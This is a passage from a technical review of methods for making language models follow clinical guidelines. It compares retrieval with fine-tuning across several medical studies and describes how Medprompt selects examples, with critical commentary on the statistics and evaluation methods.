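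Giuffrè and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-4 Turbo: the baseline, the model with one retrieved paragraph, the model with ten retrieved paragraphs, and a fine-tuned model that received no guideline text. The baseline prompt included instructions, which makes it a fairer starting point than the bare questions used in 2024. But the researchers wrote a separate prompt for each version, so differences in wording may explain a little of the gap in their results.

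For retrieval, they used the guideline in its reformatted version, with the tables as lists. An embedding model turned each chunk of it into a list of 3,072 numbers, and did the same with each question. The search then ranked the chunks by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two such lists point in the same direction. For a question q and a chunk c, it is

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

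The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only their direction affects the score. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. The chunks with the highest scores go into the prompt.

### Choosing the size and number of chunks

The researchers divided the guideline in three ways: into single sentences, into blocks of 512 tokens that overlapped by 100, and into paragraphs whose boundaries they marked by hand. For each, they varied the number of retrieved chunks from 1 to 25 and generated ten answers at every setting. They then measured how similar the answers were to reference answers the hepatologists had written, again by comparing embeddings.

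Sentences gave a similarity of 55% to 70%, fixed blocks 60% to 78%, and paragraphs 81% to 90%. With paragraphs, the improvement levelled off after about ten chunks. The researchers therefore kept paragraphs and continued with two settings, one chunk and ten chunks. They attribute the result to paragraphs keeping related statements together. A single sentence may give a recommendation without its exception, and a block of fixed length can end in the middle of a rule.

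There are two reasons to treat this choice as provisional. First, the team tuned the chunks on the same 15 questions it later used to test the system. Second, similarity to a reference answer is a poor guide to accuracy, because an answer that names the wrong drug can share nearly all its words with one that names the right drug. In the first experiment, accuracy rose from 67% to 99% while the embedding-based similarity score rose only from 0.954 to 0.957.

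The second experiment shows the same weakness. Giuffrè and colleagues describe the gain in similarity from using ten paragraphs instead of one as not dramatic, yet the share of answers that one of the two expert panels judged accurate rose from 60% to 93%. Splitting guidelines into paragraphs is a sensible default, but the experts did not grade answers based on sentences or fixed blocks.

### Two rounds of fine-tuning

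The researchers used OpenAI's training service to fine-tune GPT-4 Turbo in two stages. They first trained it on the text of the European guideline, then on a set that added question-answer pairs written to cover everything in the guideline. These pairs differed from the 15 test questions. At both stages, the researchers validated the model by measuring its loss on the American hepatitis C guideline, which was not in the training set. They did not set aside part of the European guideline for this because that would have left gaps in what the model learned.

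| Stage | Tokens used | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline text | 723,837 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Question-answer pairs added | 172,887 | 0.01 | 1.34 |

OpenAI does not disclose exactly how it calculates these figures. If they are average negative log-probabilities per token, as is usual, a training loss of 0.45 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of e^−0.45, or about 0.64. At a loss of 0.01 the probability is about 0.99, so by the end of training the model could reproduce its training answers almost word for word. On the American text, the typical probability fell from about 0.38 to 0.26.

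Falling training loss with rising validation loss is the classic sign of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training material instead of learning something it can apply to new questions. That would be a concern here, as in the RSV vaccine example, because a doctor's question will never exactly match what the model has memorised.

But the American guideline is poorly suited to this purpose, because different experts wrote it, in different words and with some different recommendations. Its text should be somewhat less predictable to a model that has learned the European advice well, and that alone would widen the gap. The validation material may also have changed form between the stages, in which case 0.97 and 1.34 are not directly comparable. New questions about patients, answered according to the European guideline, would have been a better check.

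The losses suggest heavy memorisation but don't show how much harm it did. Giuffrè and colleagues used OpenAI's automatic settings for the number of passes through the data, the batch size and the learning rate, and acknowledge that these may not be the best settings for guidelines. Their results are a fair test of fine-tuning as a hospital might first try it, but a more careful training run might have done better, so they probably don't show the best that fine-tuning can do.

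### How two panels graded the answers

Two panels of four hepatologists graded the answers without knowing which version had written them. The first panel consisted of leading authors of the guideline. The second came from a specialist hospital in Milan and had no part in writing it. Each expert judged whether an answer was entirely correct and whether it was clear, and scored its accuracy out of ten.

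| Version | Accurate (guideline authors) | Accurate (Milan panel) | Score out of ten (authors / Milan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36.6% | 50.0% | 6.4 / 7.2 |
| One paragraph | 81.7% | 60.0% | 8.1 / 7.4 |
| Ten paragraphs | 91.7% | 93.3% | 9.5 / 8.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 71.7% | 76.7% | 8.3 / 8.3 |

Both panels ranked answers based on ten paragraphs highest and baseline answers lowest, and both found that ten paragraphs and fine-tuning each improved significantly on the baseline. The guideline authors accepted more answers based on one paragraph than answers from the fine-tuned model, but the Milan panel preferred the fine-tuned model and found no significant benefit from a single paragraph.

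Ten paragraphs may work better than one because many of the questions draw on more than one part of the guideline. One question is about a 75-year-old who takes dabigatran, a blood thinner, and whose viral genotype is unknown. Answering it requires both the advice on treating without a genotype and the entry on dabigatran, which are unlikely to be in the same paragraph.

The evidence that ten-paragraph retrieval beats fine-tuning is less consistent than the ranking suggests. On the yes-or-no grades, retrieval led by 20 percentage points among the guideline authors and by about 17 in Milan. The published table marks the smaller gap as significant (p = 0.010, against a threshold of 0.012) and the larger one as not significant. Each panel gave 60 grades per version, so both results cannot be right if they came from the same test. The guideline authors gave 55 accepting grades to retrieval and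 43 to fine-tuning, and a standard chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.005. On the ten-point scale, by contrast, the guideline authors scored retrieval significantly higher, and the Milan panel saw practically no difference.

The 60 grades are also not independent, because they are four experts' opinions on each of 15 answers. The experts saw only the first answer that each version gave to a question. When all four agree, a single answer moves a version's score by 6.7 points. The 20-point lead among the guideline authors therefore equals about three answers, and the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

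The graders also often disagreed about whether an answer was accurate. Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) ranged from 0.24 to 0.68. For the fine-tuned model, it was 0.39 among the graders who had written the guideline. Given how many answers they accepted, this implies that two of them gave an answer the same verdict only about three times in four.

Giuffrè and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the yes-or-no format and recommend finer scales. The guideline authors agreed well on the ten-point scale, with intraclass correlations between 0.76 and 0.87, where 1 would mean that all the differences in scores came from the answers rather than the graders. For the Milan panel, though, the correlation was below 0.5 for three of the four versions. A finer scale helped one panel much more than the other, so the format can't fully explain the disagreement.

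### Treatment for 25 simulated patients

The test that came closest to measuring guideline adherence used 25 invented patients. Each description gave the patient's age, sex, genotype, viral load, earlier treatment, liver scarring, kidney function, other illnesses and medicines, and the model had to recommend antivirals. Four hepatologists who had not written the cases decided by majority vote which treatments were acceptable, and further expert review settled the cases without a majority. Each version of the model answered all 25 cases ten times.

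An answer counted as correct only if it named every acceptable treatment and no unacceptable one. Median accuracy was 24% for the baseline, 58% with one paragraph, 76% with ten paragraphs and 66% after fine-tuning. All three methods were significantly better than the baseline. The researchers don't report a test comparing retrieval with fine-tuning, and the ten-point difference between the two equals only two or three patients out of 25.

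Giuffrè also reports a more lenient measure, which accepts an incomplete list if it contains at least one acceptable treatment and nothing wrong. On this measure the four versions scored 30%, 70%, 87% and 68%. Ten-paragraph retrieval gained 11 points over the strict measure, while the fine-tuned model gained only two. It seems that when retrieval failed, it often just left out an option, whereas the fine-tuned model's failures nearly always involved a wrong treatment or no acceptable one, which is worse for a patient.

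A program could score well on the lenient measure without using any information about the patient. The experts accepted sofosbuvir with velpatasvir for 23 of the 25 patients, so a program that always printed that combination would score 92%, which is better than any version of GPT-4 Turbo. It is harder to score well on the strict measure without reading the case, so the strict results are better evidence that guideline text and fine-tuning both helped the model choose treatments.

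The standard in this test was also what the hepatologists would prescribe, which may not always match the guideline. For two of the drug combinations, they initially agreed on only 20 of the 25 patients. If the experts departed from the guideline's wording, a model that followed it exactly would have lost points.

### Was retrieval the better method?

Giuffrè and colleagues conclude that both methods markedly improve GPT-4 Turbo's answers and that retrieving ten paragraphs brings the greatest gains. The first conclusion is well supported for this guideline and model, since both panels and the treatment test showed large improvements over the baseline. The second is plausible, since ten-paragraph retrieval had the highest accuracy in every comparison, but its lead over fine-tuning was measured on 15 questions and 25 patients with one disease.

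Retrieval led even though a single, stable guideline should suit fine-tuning. But the retrieval system had well-prepared text and the best settings the team could find, while the fine-tuned model had default training settings. Neither experiment compared retrieval with putting the whole guideline in the prompt. The 99% result from 2024 and the 92% result from 2025 come from different questions and graders, so they don't show whether ten paragraphs work better or worse than the full document.

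The hepatitis C experiment also had no combined system. The abstract of Giuffrè's thesis attributes the top score of 9.45 out of ten to retrieval and fine-tuning together, but the thesis's own results table lists that score for ten-paragraph retrieval alone.

The thesis includes a combined system in a related study of bleeding in the upper digestive tract. Gastroenterologists graded ten answers to each of 13 questions.

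| Model | Baseline | Guidelines in prompt | Fine-tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 87.7% | 88.5% | 83.1% |

Combining the methods didn't improve either model, and it also brought no improvement on 40 multiple-choice questions or on 117 questions that trainee doctors had asked during simulated emergencies. The differences among the three adapted versions are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't show that combining does harm. A likely reason is that both methods supplied much the same guideline content, so the second had little left to correct.

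In this study, fine-tuning also did as well as providing the guideline text, whereas in the hepatitis C experiment it did worse. Results with weaker models were mixed. On the 13 questions, fine-tuning lowered the score of the small Llama 2 7B from 26.9% to 20.8%, while retrieval raised it to 61.5%. On the trainees' questions, fine-tuning raised the score of the much larger Llama 2 70B from 38.5% to 72.6%, and retrieval improved it very little. The Llama models could not read long prompts, so they received only the best-matching paragraph, which may have limited the benefit of retrieval.

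Researchers are still testing guideline text on newer models. *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency* tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on 34 questions about anaesthesia for orthopaedic surgery, which each model answered three times with relevant excerpts and three times without. It reports improvements in how often evaluators preferred the answers and how closely repeated answers matched. Neither is the same as adherence, since a model can repeat the same wrong dose three times in well-written prose. It is still unclear how much of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from guideline text would remain with a current model, which starts from a higher baseline.

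## Retrieval from national and hospital guidelines

The hepatitis C experiments used a single guideline that researchers had reformatted by hand. A hospital doctor's question might fall under any of several hundred guidelines, so a search has to find the right document as well as the right paragraph. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) built such a system for 300 NICE guidelines in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*. The guidelines average 9,611 words and total about 2.9 million, which is too much text to fit in even GPT-4.1's context window of a million tokens.

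### From the guideline to the prompt

Lewis and colleagues downloaded the guidelines as structured files instead of PDFs, which preserved the headings, lists and tables. They split each document at its main headings, then split any piece longer than 600 tokens at a subheading or paragraph break, with an overlap of 50 tokens. They merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens with their neighbours. This produced 10,195 chunks.

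An embedding model called Voyage-3-Large then turned each chunk into a list of 2,048 numbers. The system compares each question with every chunk by cosine similarity, as in the hepatitis C study. It scales every list to a length of 1, so the formula reduces to a sum of products:

cos(q, c) = q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₙcₙ

Suppose, for illustration, that each list had only two numbers and that a question about drug doses in severe kidney disease became (0.8, 0.6). Three chunks would rank as follows:

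| Chunk | Numbers | Similarity to the question | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses in kidney disease | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 | 1 |
| Diet in kidney disease | (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 | 2 |
| Vaccination against RSV | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 | 3 |

A high score means that the question and the chunk are about the same thing, but the patient may still not meet the rule's conditions. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, the user asks whether to consider dissolving a clot through a catheter in people who have had symptoms of deep vein thrombosis for a month. The matching NICE passage has a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.15 for a passage about hormone replacement therapy. But the matching passage recommends considering the treatment only when symptoms have lasted less than 14 days, so the model still has to compare the month of symptoms with that limit.

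The system also runs a keyword search with a standard formula called BM25. It scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. If a word appears in n of the N chunks, its weight is

IDF = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1)

Keyword search gives a drug name that appears in five of 10,195 chunks a weight of about 7.5, and a common word that appears in 5,000 a weight of about 0.7. It is therefore good at finding unusual drug names, but unlike an embedding model, it can't match "kidney failure" with "renal impairment".

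To merge the two rankings, the system gives each chunk a score that depends on its position in both:

score(c) = Σₘ wₘ / (k + rankₘ(c))

Here wₘ is the weight of search method m, and k is a constant that limits the advantage of the top positions. With both weights set to 1 and k = 60, a chunk that ranks first by embedding and 30th by keyword scores 1/61 + 1/90 ≈ 0.028. A chunk that ranks second by one method and third by the other scores 1/62 + 1/63 ≈ 0.032, so it ranks higher overall.

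Next, a reranking model reads the question together with each candidate chunk and scores how well the chunk answers it. This is more precise than comparing two lists of numbers, but the model has to process every pair from scratch. Reranking all the chunks for the study's 7,901 test questions would have required scoring about 80 million pairs, so the system reranks only the top 15 for each question.

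The ten best chunks then go into the prompt, which instructs the model to answer only from them and to reply that it found no relevant NICE guideline if they don't help. Lewis and colleagues did not systematically test whether models follow the last instruction when the collection contains no answer.

### How often the search succeeds

The researchers tested the search by having GPT-4.1 Nano write a question for each clinically relevant chunk, then counting how often the system returned the chunk each question came from.

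| Search method | Correct chunk first | In top five | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 48.2% | 80.6% | 88.7% |
| Embeddings | 71.8% | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| Both | 69.9% | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| Both, then reranking | 81.0% | 98.2% | 99.1% |

Reranking put the correct chunk first much more often, but it raised the share of questions with the correct chunk in the top ten by only 0.2 percentage points. The answering model receives ten chunks with or without reranking, so reranking would matter more in a system that passes on one or two. The mean reciprocal rank of 0.814 in the paper's abstract (the average of 1 divided by the correct chunk's position) is for the combined search before reranking.

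These scores are probably higher than a hospital would get, because GPT-4.1 Nano wrote each question from the chunk itself and could reuse its terms. Lewis and colleagues attribute most of the poor results to questions that were not specific enough, which is a common problem with doctors' questions. For example, a doctor may describe a 71-year-old patient and ask what to prescribe without mentioning kidney function.

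### What the answers gained

The researchers then compared models with and without retrieval on 70 questions about NICE guidelines. They used GPT-4.1 Mini to judge faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the guideline text supports.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 34.8% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 56.6% | 98.5% |
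| GPT-4.1 Nano | 55.0% | 98.3% |

Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to search NICE's website raised its score to 88.3%, well below the purpose-built system's score. Meditron3-8B, a medical model whose training data includes guidelines, scored 43.0% without retrieval.

However, faithfulness scores don't measure accuracy. A model that answers from memory can lose points for a true statement that the passage doesn't contain, and a model that repeats only half of a rule can score 100%. The judge also made mistakes. The o4-mini answer that lost the most points was correct, but the judge had misread the indentation of a list of thyroid tests and concluded that one test applied only to children.

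Seven NHS clinicians rated the retrieval-based answers to the same 70 questions. GPT-4.1 scored 98.7% for accuracy and o4-mini 96.6%. On average, each clinician considered one GPT-4.1 answer and three o4-mini answers unsafe, mostly because the answers left out details such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. Faithfulness scores can't detect such omissions. The clinicians did not rate any answers written without retrieval, so the study doesn't show how much retrieval improved accuracy.

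### The same model with and without the guideline

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) do make that comparison, using 50 questions they wrote about the German guideline for oral cancer. Of these, 39 ask for facts or for the strength of a recommendation, and only five describe a patient.

Their original experiment, from late 2025, compared six products. Three surgeons rated the answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. A custom ChatGPT using GPT-5 with the guideline uploaded averaged 3.80. Four open models without the guideline averaged between 2.54 and 2.86.

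That gap could come from the guideline or from GPT-5 itself, because the experiment didn't test GPT-5 on its own. The closest thing to a control was ConsensusGPT, which also runs on GPT-5 but searches the scientific literature. It averaged 3.50, which was not significantly different from the custom version. Much of the custom version's lead over the open models may therefore be unrelated to the guideline.

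In July 2026, the researchers ran a paired experiment that removes this ambiguity. Each of five models answered every question with and without retrieved passages, under the same instructions. A model's existing ability affects both of its scores, so the difference between them measures what the passages add. The search worked much like the NICE system's but supplied five chunks, and the correct text was among them for 92% of the questions.

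| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Gain (95% interval) | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% → 2% |
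| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% → 4% |

The average gain was 0.64 points on a five-point scale. It was largest for the weaker models and not statistically significant for DeepSeek or GPT-5, which had less room to improve. On 25 further questions drawn from the guideline's recommendations, the average gain was 1.11 points. GPT-5's gain of 0.64 on these questions was significant, so strong models can still benefit when a question depends on a specific recommendation. On 20 questions from a second guideline, about a drug-related disease of the jawbone, the average gain was 1.07 points.

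The scores in the table come from an automated judge because the experts could tell which answers used retrieval. Vollmer and colleagues deleted all citations from the answers to hide this, but the experts still identified the retrieval-based ones 98.5% of the time. The experts' average rating for the custom version of ChatGPT also rose from 3.80 to 4.78 between the two rounds, a larger change than the effect being studied.

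The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, whose developer had no model in the test. It received the question, a reference answer taken from the guideline, and the response without citations. It rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and separately flagged hallucinations, meaning claims that contradict the reference answer or established knowledge, or that contain invented details.

The judge's ratings matched the experts' well, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But those experts could tell which answers used retrieval, so the agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. Automated judges' known preference for long answers is unlikely to explain the gain from retrieval, because retrieval cut the average answer from 484 words to 264, and a gain of 0.48 points remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

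Vollmer and colleagues put most weight on measures that need no judge, such as whether an answer cites a location in the retrieved text. Between 51% and 89% of answers did this with retrieval, and none did without it. Such citations help a doctor check the advice, but a model that has received no passages can't cite them, so the difference isn't evidence that retrieval makes answers more accurate.

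The fall in hallucinations, from an average of 42% of answers to 4%, is more informative because it appeared in all five models. The exact rates are less certain, because the judge flagged 36% of Mistral's answers without retrieval, while the surgeons in the original experiment had flagged only 1.3% of that model's answers. The reduction is more trustworthy than either rate because the same judge assessed the answers with and without retrieval.

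### Printing the guideline's own lines

A model given the right passage can still change a dose or drop an exception when it writes the answer. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, tested a system in which the model selects lines from a guideline instead of writing the answer. The model first picks one guideline from a list of University College London Hospitals guidelines. It then receives that guideline with every line numbered and returns only the numbers of the relevant lines. Ordinary code prints those lines word for word, so the answer can't contain invented text.

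The researchers tested this on 96 questions about acute care, with guidelines that averaged 746 words. With GPT-OSS-120B, the selected lines contained 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers, compared with 85% when the model copied out the relevant sentences instead. The line-based answers were longer, at 109 words compared with 45, and only 56% of their medical terms appeared in the reference answers, compared with 80% for copying.

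The higher coverage could be due to the prompts rather than the numbering. For selecting lines, the model had instructions to choose as many relevant lines as possible and to include doubtful ones, while for copying it had instructions to keep to the minimum.

Three of the study's authors checked the line-based answers against the guidelines. They rated 62.5% as "just right" and found unnecessary material in 29%, minor omissions in 8% and major omissions in none. A version designed to return the smallest safe set of sentences had major omissions in 17% of its answers. For urgent care, including a few extra lines is probably better than risking a major omission.

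Line selection returns more excess text when documents are longer. On NICE guidelines of about 5,000 words, GPT-5 Mini selected 441 words per answer, while the reference answers averaged 28. It worked better to have the model draft an answer from memory, then pick out guideline sentences that supported or corrected the draft. This covered 97% of the medical terms in 193 words, compared with 94% for line selection.

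The system does not apply the rules it retrieves to the patient. For the 71-year-old with an eGFR of 24, it could print the sentence about values below 30, but the doctor would have to compare the two numbers. It can also pick the wrong lines, and the reviewers considered four of the 96 answers irrelevant. The test left out tables and flowcharts, where many dosing rules appear. Ive and colleagues also did not test a version in which the model wrote its own answer from the same text, so they don't show how many errors the restriction prevents.

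### When retrieval makes answers worse

The review by Patel and colleagues includes several systems that did worse with retrieval. The largest test comes from Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, who gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2,000 real emergency department cases. The model had to judge how urgent each case was, suggest a specialty and predict the diagnosis. These are its scores when it had the patient's vital signs:

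| Task | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact urgency level | 64.4% | 65.8% |
| Urgency level, allowing one level too urgent | 82.4% | 77.2% |
| Specialty | 78.9% | 77.3% |
| Diagnosis | 70.3% | 69.8% |

Retrieval slightly improved the score for the exact urgency level and lowered the other scores. But the system searched 30 million abstracts of medical research, not guidelines. An abstract about chest pain rarely specifies how soon a patient needs a doctor. Gaber and colleagues also suggest that models don't learn from research papers to choose the more urgent level when in doubt, which would explain the largest drop. The experiment is good evidence that searching an unsuitable collection can lower scores, but it provides little evidence about searching guidelines.

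A review by Patel and colleagues reports that when a German emergency department system searched guidelines by meaning, 23% of its answers contained formal errors, and that physicians found the version without retrieval most useful. The review doesn't define "formal errors", so the 23% can't be taken as the share of medically wrong answers. The original study, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Decision-Making in Emergency Care*, concludes that retrieval made guidelines easier to find but that medical accuracy and usability needed more work.

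In a sleep-medicine study by some of the review's authors, retrieval at first lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B by 7.1%. The researchers then divided the source text along its table of contents, into segments of 512 tokens, and combined keyword search with an embedding model trained on medical text. After these changes, retrieval improved how often the model's first diagnosis was right by an average of 6.1%. The answering model was the same, so the problem had been the retrieved text. Because the researchers changed both the segments and the search, it isn't clear which change helped more.

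### Finding the passage and using it

A retrieval system can give a wrong answer because the search missed the relevant passage or because the model misused it. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) distinguished these two causes in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*. They asked four models 85 questions about two German guidelines, one on stroke and one on narrowed neck arteries, and supplied five chunks of text per question. Retrieval raised GPT-4o mini from 20.0% correct to 57.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 70.6%.

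The four models gave 50 wrong answers with retrieval. In 40 of them, the search had not supplied the necessary information. Some passages described stents when the question was about surgery on the same artery, and some tables had become unreadable. In eight cases, the model had adequate text but misused it, for example by misreading the age limits for an operation that relieves pressure after a stroke. The other two errors were due to poorly worded questions.

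The 80% share of errors attributed to the search covers only answers the experts rated as wrong. They rated another 78 answers as inaccurate, a category that included incomplete answers, and the researchers did not analyse what caused these. Answers that left out exceptions or qualifiers would often fall into this category, so the true share of errors made in using the retrieved text may be higher.

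The balance also depends on the task. Chen and colleagues avoided search by putting the full guideline in the prompt, but models still made many wrong decisions about patients. By contrast, when Vollmer and colleagues replaced search with the correct section of the oral cancer guideline, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 4.44 to 4.96 out of 5. Most of those questions were about what the guideline says. The search had usually found a correct passage too, so incomplete or distracting chunks probably caused part of the difference in accuracy.

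A developer can work out which problem to fix first from three rates:

P(right) = P(found) × P(right | found) + P(not found) × P(right | not found)

Suppose the search finds the relevant guideline passage for 92% of patient cases, and the model is right in 75% of cases with the passage and 30% without it. Overall accuracy is 0.92 × 0.75 + 0.08 × 0.30, or about 71%. A perfect search would raise it only to 75%, while raising the model's accuracy with the passage to 90% would bring it to 85%. If the search found the passage in only 60% of cases, overall accuracy would be 57%, and a perfect search would add 18 percentage points.

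When search is the weak point, the best fix depends on the guideline collection. On the German guidelines used by Vach and colleagues, keyword search returned the right chunk among the top five for 82.0% of test questions, slightly ahead of the best embedding model at 78.4%. Keyword search did about as well on the NICE guidelines, at 80.6%, but embeddings did far better there. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which both teams tested, scored 92.4% on the NICE guidelines and 74.7% on the German ones.

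The difference therefore can't come from the embedding model. It may come from the language or from how the text was split, since Vach and colleagues cut PDF text into pieces of up to 1,024 characters, while the NICE system split documents by heading. A hospital should test both kinds of search on its own documents before choosing one.

### Do reasoning models still gain?

Patel and colleagues report that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained little or nothing from retrieval on a radiation oncology benchmark. They suggest that this reasoning can partly replace retrieved text. But their review includes a study in which the score of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, rose from 78.9% to 94.7% when it was given the European guideline on acute coronary syndromes (heart attacks and related emergencies).

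The two results are compatible if the benefit of retrieval depends on whether the answer lies in a particular document. A model can often work out a diagnosis from general medical knowledge, but even the strongest model needs the text to give a threshold that an expert panel changed last month, or to answer the London hospital question about whom to call for an urgent drain of abdominal fluid.

Lewis and colleagues recommend non-reasoning models for health care because GPT-4.1 gave fewer unsafe answers than o4-mini, a reasoning model. But a difference of two answers in 70 between two models is too small to support a general rule.

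Small models may benefit more from retrieval than large ones, as Mistral's result in the oral cancer benchmark suggests. *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance* makes a similar case for rheumatology, using a system that supplied three reranked passages from guidelines. But the sleep-medicine result shows that poorly chosen text can also mislead a small model. All these studies used models released in 2025 or earlier, so it is uncertain how much retrieval would help current models.

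### Fine-tuning the embedding model

Developers can also improve the search by fine-tuning the embedding model without changing the answering model. Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models*, using 400,000 documents from a German hospital. A language model wrote questions about each chunk of text, producing about 8.8 million question-chunk pairs for training. Training raised the similarity between each question and its own chunk relative to the other chunks in the batch.

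On test questions with several relevant passages, mean average precision, the main retrieval score, rose from 0.14 to 0.27. It equals 1 when every relevant passage ranks above every irrelevant one. The final answers improved much less. Their similarity to reference answers rose from 0.756 to 0.769 when the system searched many patients' records, and from 0.778 to 0.781 when it searched only the right patient's. These scores may not reflect corrections to drug names, because the hepatitis C experiments showed that similarity scores can fail to reflect drug-name errors.

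A physician checked 200 training pairs and found that in 18% the chunk didn't contain the answer, while another 6% had factual or medical errors. The language model that generated the training pairs also wrote the test questions, so part of the gain may come from learning its style. The documents were patient records, not guidelines, so the benefit for guideline search is still untested.

Fine-tuning the embedding model would probably add little to the NICE system, which already retrieves the right chunk in its top ten results for 99% of its test questions. Fine-tuning is more useful where ordinary embeddings struggle, as they did with the German stroke guidelines. It also suits guidelines that change often, because the embedding model learns to match questions to passages rather than learning the rules themselves. A revised rule therefore shouldn't require retraining.

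## Choosing the examples: from Medprompt to reasoning models

The search that finds guideline passages can also find solved cases to put in the prompt. Medprompt, which Microsoft researchers built for GPT-4 in 2023, is the best-known system for this dynamic example selection. It raised GPT-4's exam scores, but a year later the same group found that examples could lower the scores of a reasoning model. The 54 examples in the hepatitis C study had too little room to improve the results, so the evidence on examples has to come from other tasks.

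### What examples can and cannot show

Examples are good at showing a model what an answer should look like. *Prompt engineering for single-best-answer multiple-choice questions in licensing examinations* reviews ways to have models write medical exam questions. It reports that models given sample questions reproduce the tone, length and reasoning pattern of real exams, and that three to five good samples worked best. Examples could similarly teach a guideline assistant to put the dose first, or to keep the panel's word "consider" rather than change it to "give".

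Examples that include their reasoning can also show a model how to apply a rule, and they might show it when to wait for more information before recommending a drug. For instance, a solved case could describe a patient with no recent kidney result and give the answer "measure eGFR before choosing a drug". This second use is plausible, but the experiments below do not test it.

A rule that appears in none of the examples is much harder to convey. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 clinical text tasks, including medical coding, in which a model assigns standard codes to diagnoses. Scores on the coding tasks stayed at around 15% even with five examples, which the researchers attribute to the models' lack of coding knowledge. Five solved notes show what a code looks like, but they don't contain the thousands of other codes that the next note might need.

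### How Medprompt selects and uses examples

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, started from the training questions of medical exams, which come with official answers. The system prepares its store of examples once:

1. An embedding model encodes each training question.
2. GPT-4 writes step-by-step reasoning for the question and picks an answer.
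3. If the answer matches the official one, the system stores the question, the reasoning and the answer. If not, it discards the question.

It then handles each new question as follows:

1. The system embeds the new question Q and finds the five stored questions q with the smallest distance, dist(q, Q) = 1 − cos(q, Q).
2. It puts those five questions in the prompt, with their reasoning and answers, followed by the new question.
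3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

Shuffling the options matters because models tend to favour certain positions in a list, regardless of what is written there. If GPT-4 picks drug B three times and drug A twice, the final answer is drug B.

The check on stored reasoning catches only reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. GPT-4 might correctly choose drug B for a patient with an eGFR of 22 but say she needs it because she is over 70. Because the answer is correct, the system would store the case and later show the model the false rule as a good example. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that faulty reasoning can pass the check. A hospital that stores guideline cases would need someone to read the explanations.

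Even so, GPT-4's own explanations worked better than clinicians' explanations. With the same five examples for every question and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with explanations it had written and 83.8% with explanations clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. GPT-4's explanations were longer and went in smaller steps.

### What each part added

The researchers added the parts one at a time on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* gives the score at each step:

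| Prompt | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 81.7% | |
| Random examples | 83.9% | +2.2 |
| Random examples with reasoning | 87.3% | +3.4 |
| Most similar examples with reasoning | 88.4% | +1.1 |
| The same, with shuffled options and voting | 90.2% | +1.8 |

Replacing random examples with similar ones added the least, about 14 more correct answers out of 1,273. The reasoning attached to the examples added three times as much. The researchers note that these gains depend on the order in which they added the components. They did not measure how much similar examples help without the reasoning. Increasing the number of examples to 20 and votes to 11 raised accuracy only to 90.6%.

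The result mattered at the time because Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on the same questions. To avoid tailoring the prompt to the test, the researchers set aside a fifth of each dataset until the end. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on the questions set aside and 90.6% on the rest.

However, this test measured how well the model answered exam questions, which is different from following guidelines. Each MedQA question comes with four options, one of which is correct, whereas a doctor who asks what to prescribe does not supply a list of possible answers. Medprompt also improved scores on exams in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing by an average of 7.3 points, about the same as its 7.1 points on the medical datasets. It therefore seems to be a good general method for answering exam questions, and we can infer little from its success about whether a model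 will follow one panel's advice.

The voting step would also need changes, since two free-text recommendations rarely match word for word. Nori and colleagues suggest choosing the answer whose embedding is closest to the others, but they did not test this. In the hepatitis C study, embedding similarity was a poor guide to accuracy.

### Reasoning models can do worse with examples

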